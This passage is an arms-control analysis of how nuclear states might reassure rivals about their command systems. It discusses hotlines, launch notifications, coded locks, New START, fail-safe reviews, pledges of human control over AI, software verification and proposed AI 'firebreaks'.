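Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place as the thing being checked. Inspectors can count warheads at a base without learning how the president sends orders, but inspecting the system that sends those orders would show them what an attacker most wants to know.

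The model also assumes that B fully understands its own command system. A government without that understanding cannot reveal everything about the system, even to inspectors it trusts.

In one respect, though, reassurance may be easier with command systems. In the example, B would not be tempted to arm if success improved its position by less than about 1.05 (0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1)). Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting because no deal is needed. It may be the most useful case for command systems, because leaders usually want locks, careful procedures and control over the launch decision for their own reasons. A rival can therefore have some confidence in these safeguards without an inspection. It can be least confident about governments that fear an attack on their leaders, since they have the most to gain from automation or predelegation.

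Measures to reassure a rival differ widely in what they expose:

| Measure | What the rival learns | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whatever the other government decides to say | It can check who is calling, but not whether the message is true |
| Launch notification | When and where a test missile will fly | Yes, by watching the launch |
| Sharing the idea of coded locks | How to protect its own weapons | Not without access to the other side's weapons |
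| New START data exchange | The numbers, types and bases of long-range weapons | Yes, with satellites and inspections |
| Fail-safe review | That a review took place, and perhaps its main conclusions | Hardly |
| Pledge of human control | What the other government promises about launch decisions | There is no agreed method |

### Hotlines and launch notices

Hotlines reveal almost nothing about a command system, which is one reason rivals have been willing to set them up. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban crisis harder to manage. A hotline lets a government explain an accident quickly, but a government planning an attack could also use it to claim the attack was an accident. Hotlines also help only if governments use them, and India did not use its hotline when its missile landed in Pakistan.

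American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 for the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication. A Chinese spokesperson said the officers had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they also discussed additional channels.

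Washington and Beijing had already agreed in September to create a channel for incidents involving AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Practice would also help when a government does not yet know whether its own software caused an incident and its officials need to say so without sounding evasive.

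Launch notices are easier to check. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The receiving state can use satellites and radars to compare the notice with the actual flight. The notice doesn't include who ordered the launch or how, so it exposes very little of the sender's command system. It can still fail to reach the radar crews, as Norway's did in 1995.

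After suspending New START, Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to the 1988 agreement. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported that Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal.

Both the agreement and the appeal leave out cruise missiles. Analysts cited in Shulha's *The US, Ukraine and 39 Other Countries Call for Advance Notice of Ballistic Missile Launches* counted at least 13 Russian tests of the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile between 2017 and 2019. India and Pakistan have had their own agreement on ballistic missile tests since 2005, but it would not have covered the cruise missile that India fired by accident in 2022. States also cannot give advance notice of an accident, so notifications and hotlines work best together.

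### Sharing the idea of a lock

A state can sometimes make itself safer by helping a rival keep control of its own weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the new American permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. Other governments could then copy the idea without learning the codes or the design.

Sharing the technology itself is more difficult. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan to secure its nuclear weapons, but had not given it these locks. Some American officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the same worry had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch that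 could disable their weapons. Pakistan says it has developed its own locks. As of late 2026, there is no public programme for giving such locks to a rival.

A rival cannot tell from a state's description of its weapon locks whether the state uses them. But if the rival copies the locks, its own weapons become safer, even if the state lied about using them. The locks mainly protect against unauthorised use, and a state that fears decapitation may still not want to advertise its strictest ones.

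### What ended with New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Twice a year, the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers and the bases where they kept them. Each could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design.

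These exchanges show that rivals can reveal much without exposing their command systems. Neither side had to disclose its launch codes, its warning software or the current position of a submarine on patrol. The lists did include the bases of mobile missiles, which gives an attacker some help, and Green and Long's work on tracking shows why this might worry China more than Russia. But satellites could already find most of the bases, so the treaty increased the danger less than it would have for a small, hidden arsenal.

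Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting the main limits, and no talks on a replacement had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In August a source told Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

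On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits, data exchanges or inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it also sets no timetable.

The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze, because silos and submarines are large. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone, so verifying the promise about warheads would require inspections like those that have ended.

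### Reviews that no rival has to believe

A fail-safe review is an independent study of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority, and how to prevent it. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. The review led the navy to change its missile submarines so that, from 1997, crews needed a code from outside the submarine to launch. Congress ordered another review in 2021.

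A rival may hear that such a review took place, but it cannot check whether the reviewers saw everything or whether the government followed their advice. Unlike a treaty, though, a review can reduce the danger even if no rival trusts it, because it changes the system itself. It is also the only measure in the table aimed directly at inscrutability.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. It argued that earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but that both assumptions may now be unsafe. It also said that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, and its AI experts would need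 access to secrets that most AI engineers are not cleared to see.

Governments could publish the questions their reviewers asked but not the answers. For example, a government could disclose that it had checked whether its warning sensors shared any software. Rivals could then copy the check, and the disclosure would reveal no particular weakness, although it might prompt a rival to find out whether the sensors do share software.

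### Promises to keep a human in control

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. The statement did not define human control, create a legal duty or provide for any checks.

Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks covered military action in general and did not mention nuclear weapons. He cited no joint text, and the declaration with Russia from the same week does not mention AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither country had explained how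 the promise would work.

A president who discusses a warning with advisers, looks at the original sensor data and decides to wait is in control. Without a definition of human control, an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation could also count as a human in control. The American pledge is compatible with the STRATCOM head's statement in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

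The pledges still have some value because they give officials who oppose automation something to cite, and a leader who announced an automatic launch system would be breaking a public promise. If most leaders already want to keep the launch decision for themselves, they may keep their pledges without inspections. But the pledges offer little reassurance about a leader who thinks only a machine could retaliate in time.

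### Why software is so hard to check

Suppose China invited American inspectors to examine its launch software, and they found that a person had to approve every order. They would still need to know that this was the program China used, that no other program could send an order, and that nobody would change it after they left. A country can replace a program in minutes, much faster than it can replace a warship. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of cheating successfully in a short time is high, so monitoring has to be very good.

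To rule out a second route for orders, the inspectors would have to trace every connection in the system, which would give them a map of what to attack. They would probably also find programming errors that American hackers could use later. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* describes hidden break-ins that would require such errors.

Letting inspectors read the program would not be enough to reassure China's rivals, even if China had nothing to hide. If part of it was a neural network, the inspectors could not predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar warning. And human control depends on things outside the program, such as how much time officers have, what they see on their screens and whether their superiors punish them for disagreeing with the computer.

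A neutral inspector could avoid some of these problems by telling the United States only whether China was keeping its promise. Coe and Vaynman consider this solution for arms control in general, and warn that both sides have to trust the inspector to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated, which suggests that such trust may be hard to establish.

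### What verification research could add

Engineers have a partial answer for warheads. A device called an information barrier takes a detailed measurement but shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green light for a real warhead. A zero-knowledge proof can show that two warheads are the same without revealing what is in them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains that such methods help only if the host can also be sure that the equipment collects nothing else. To prove this, the inspecting country may have to reveal how its equipment works.

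Similar methods exist for software. A computer can turn a program into a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes completely if even one letter of the program changes. China could give the United States the hash of its launch software now, and a neutral inspector could check later that the software still matched it. The United States would learn that the inspected copy had not changed, but not how the program worked, whether it was safe, or whether China was using it.

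A more promising idea is to check only a small part of the system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers to stop AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be a simple device that blocks every launch order unless a person enters a code. Engineers can thoroughly test a device with so few functions, and the rest of the software could stay secret.

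Even a perfect firebreak would not stop an officer from entering the code based on wrong information from the AI. A rival also could not be certain that every order had to pass through the firebreak. Countries could still share the design, as McNaughton shared the idea of coded locks, and each could install it for its own protection. The proposal is at an early stage, and the nuclear states have not held sustained talks about how to put human control into practice.

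Other researchers want to verify how countries train AI. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that specialised chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with a country's account of its training to check whether it had secretly built a model that an agreement prohibited. This could work for the largest models because they need thousands of chips in big data centres, which are hard to hide. It would not help much with launch software, which might run on a single ordinary computer. A country could also train a model legally and connect it to its missiles afterwards.

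AI could also improve monitoring, for example by searching satellite images for new missile silos. But the same software can also find command posts, so *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* is fairly pessimistic about whether such tools will lead to more agreements. They are most helpful when they can be used from outside the monitored country, because that country then doesn't have to admit inspectors.

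### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a way around the software problem in a 2021 report on AI and international stability. They suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972 after several dangerous encounters between their navies. The two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal before risky manoeuvres, and they met every year to discuss complaints.

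Countries could tell whether a ship's captain was following the 1972 rules without inspecting the ship's equipment. An agreement on autonomous systems could likewise regulate what a drone does while keeping its program secret. It could specify how far an uncrewed vessel must stay from another country's submarines, what signals it must give, and whom to call if it behaves strangely. A rival could check the distance and the signals with its own sensors.

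Being too precise about how a drone behaves would carry some risk. If everyone knew that a drone always turned away when another ship came within 500 metres, an enemy could use that rule to push it out of an area. Countries might therefore agree on minimum distances and signals but keep the rest of a drone's behaviour secret.

Such an agreement could prevent a drone's mistake from starting a crisis in which nuclear command software would matter, even though it would not cover that software. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. The planned American and Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry the phone calls, but the two governments have published no rules for how their autonomous systems should behave.
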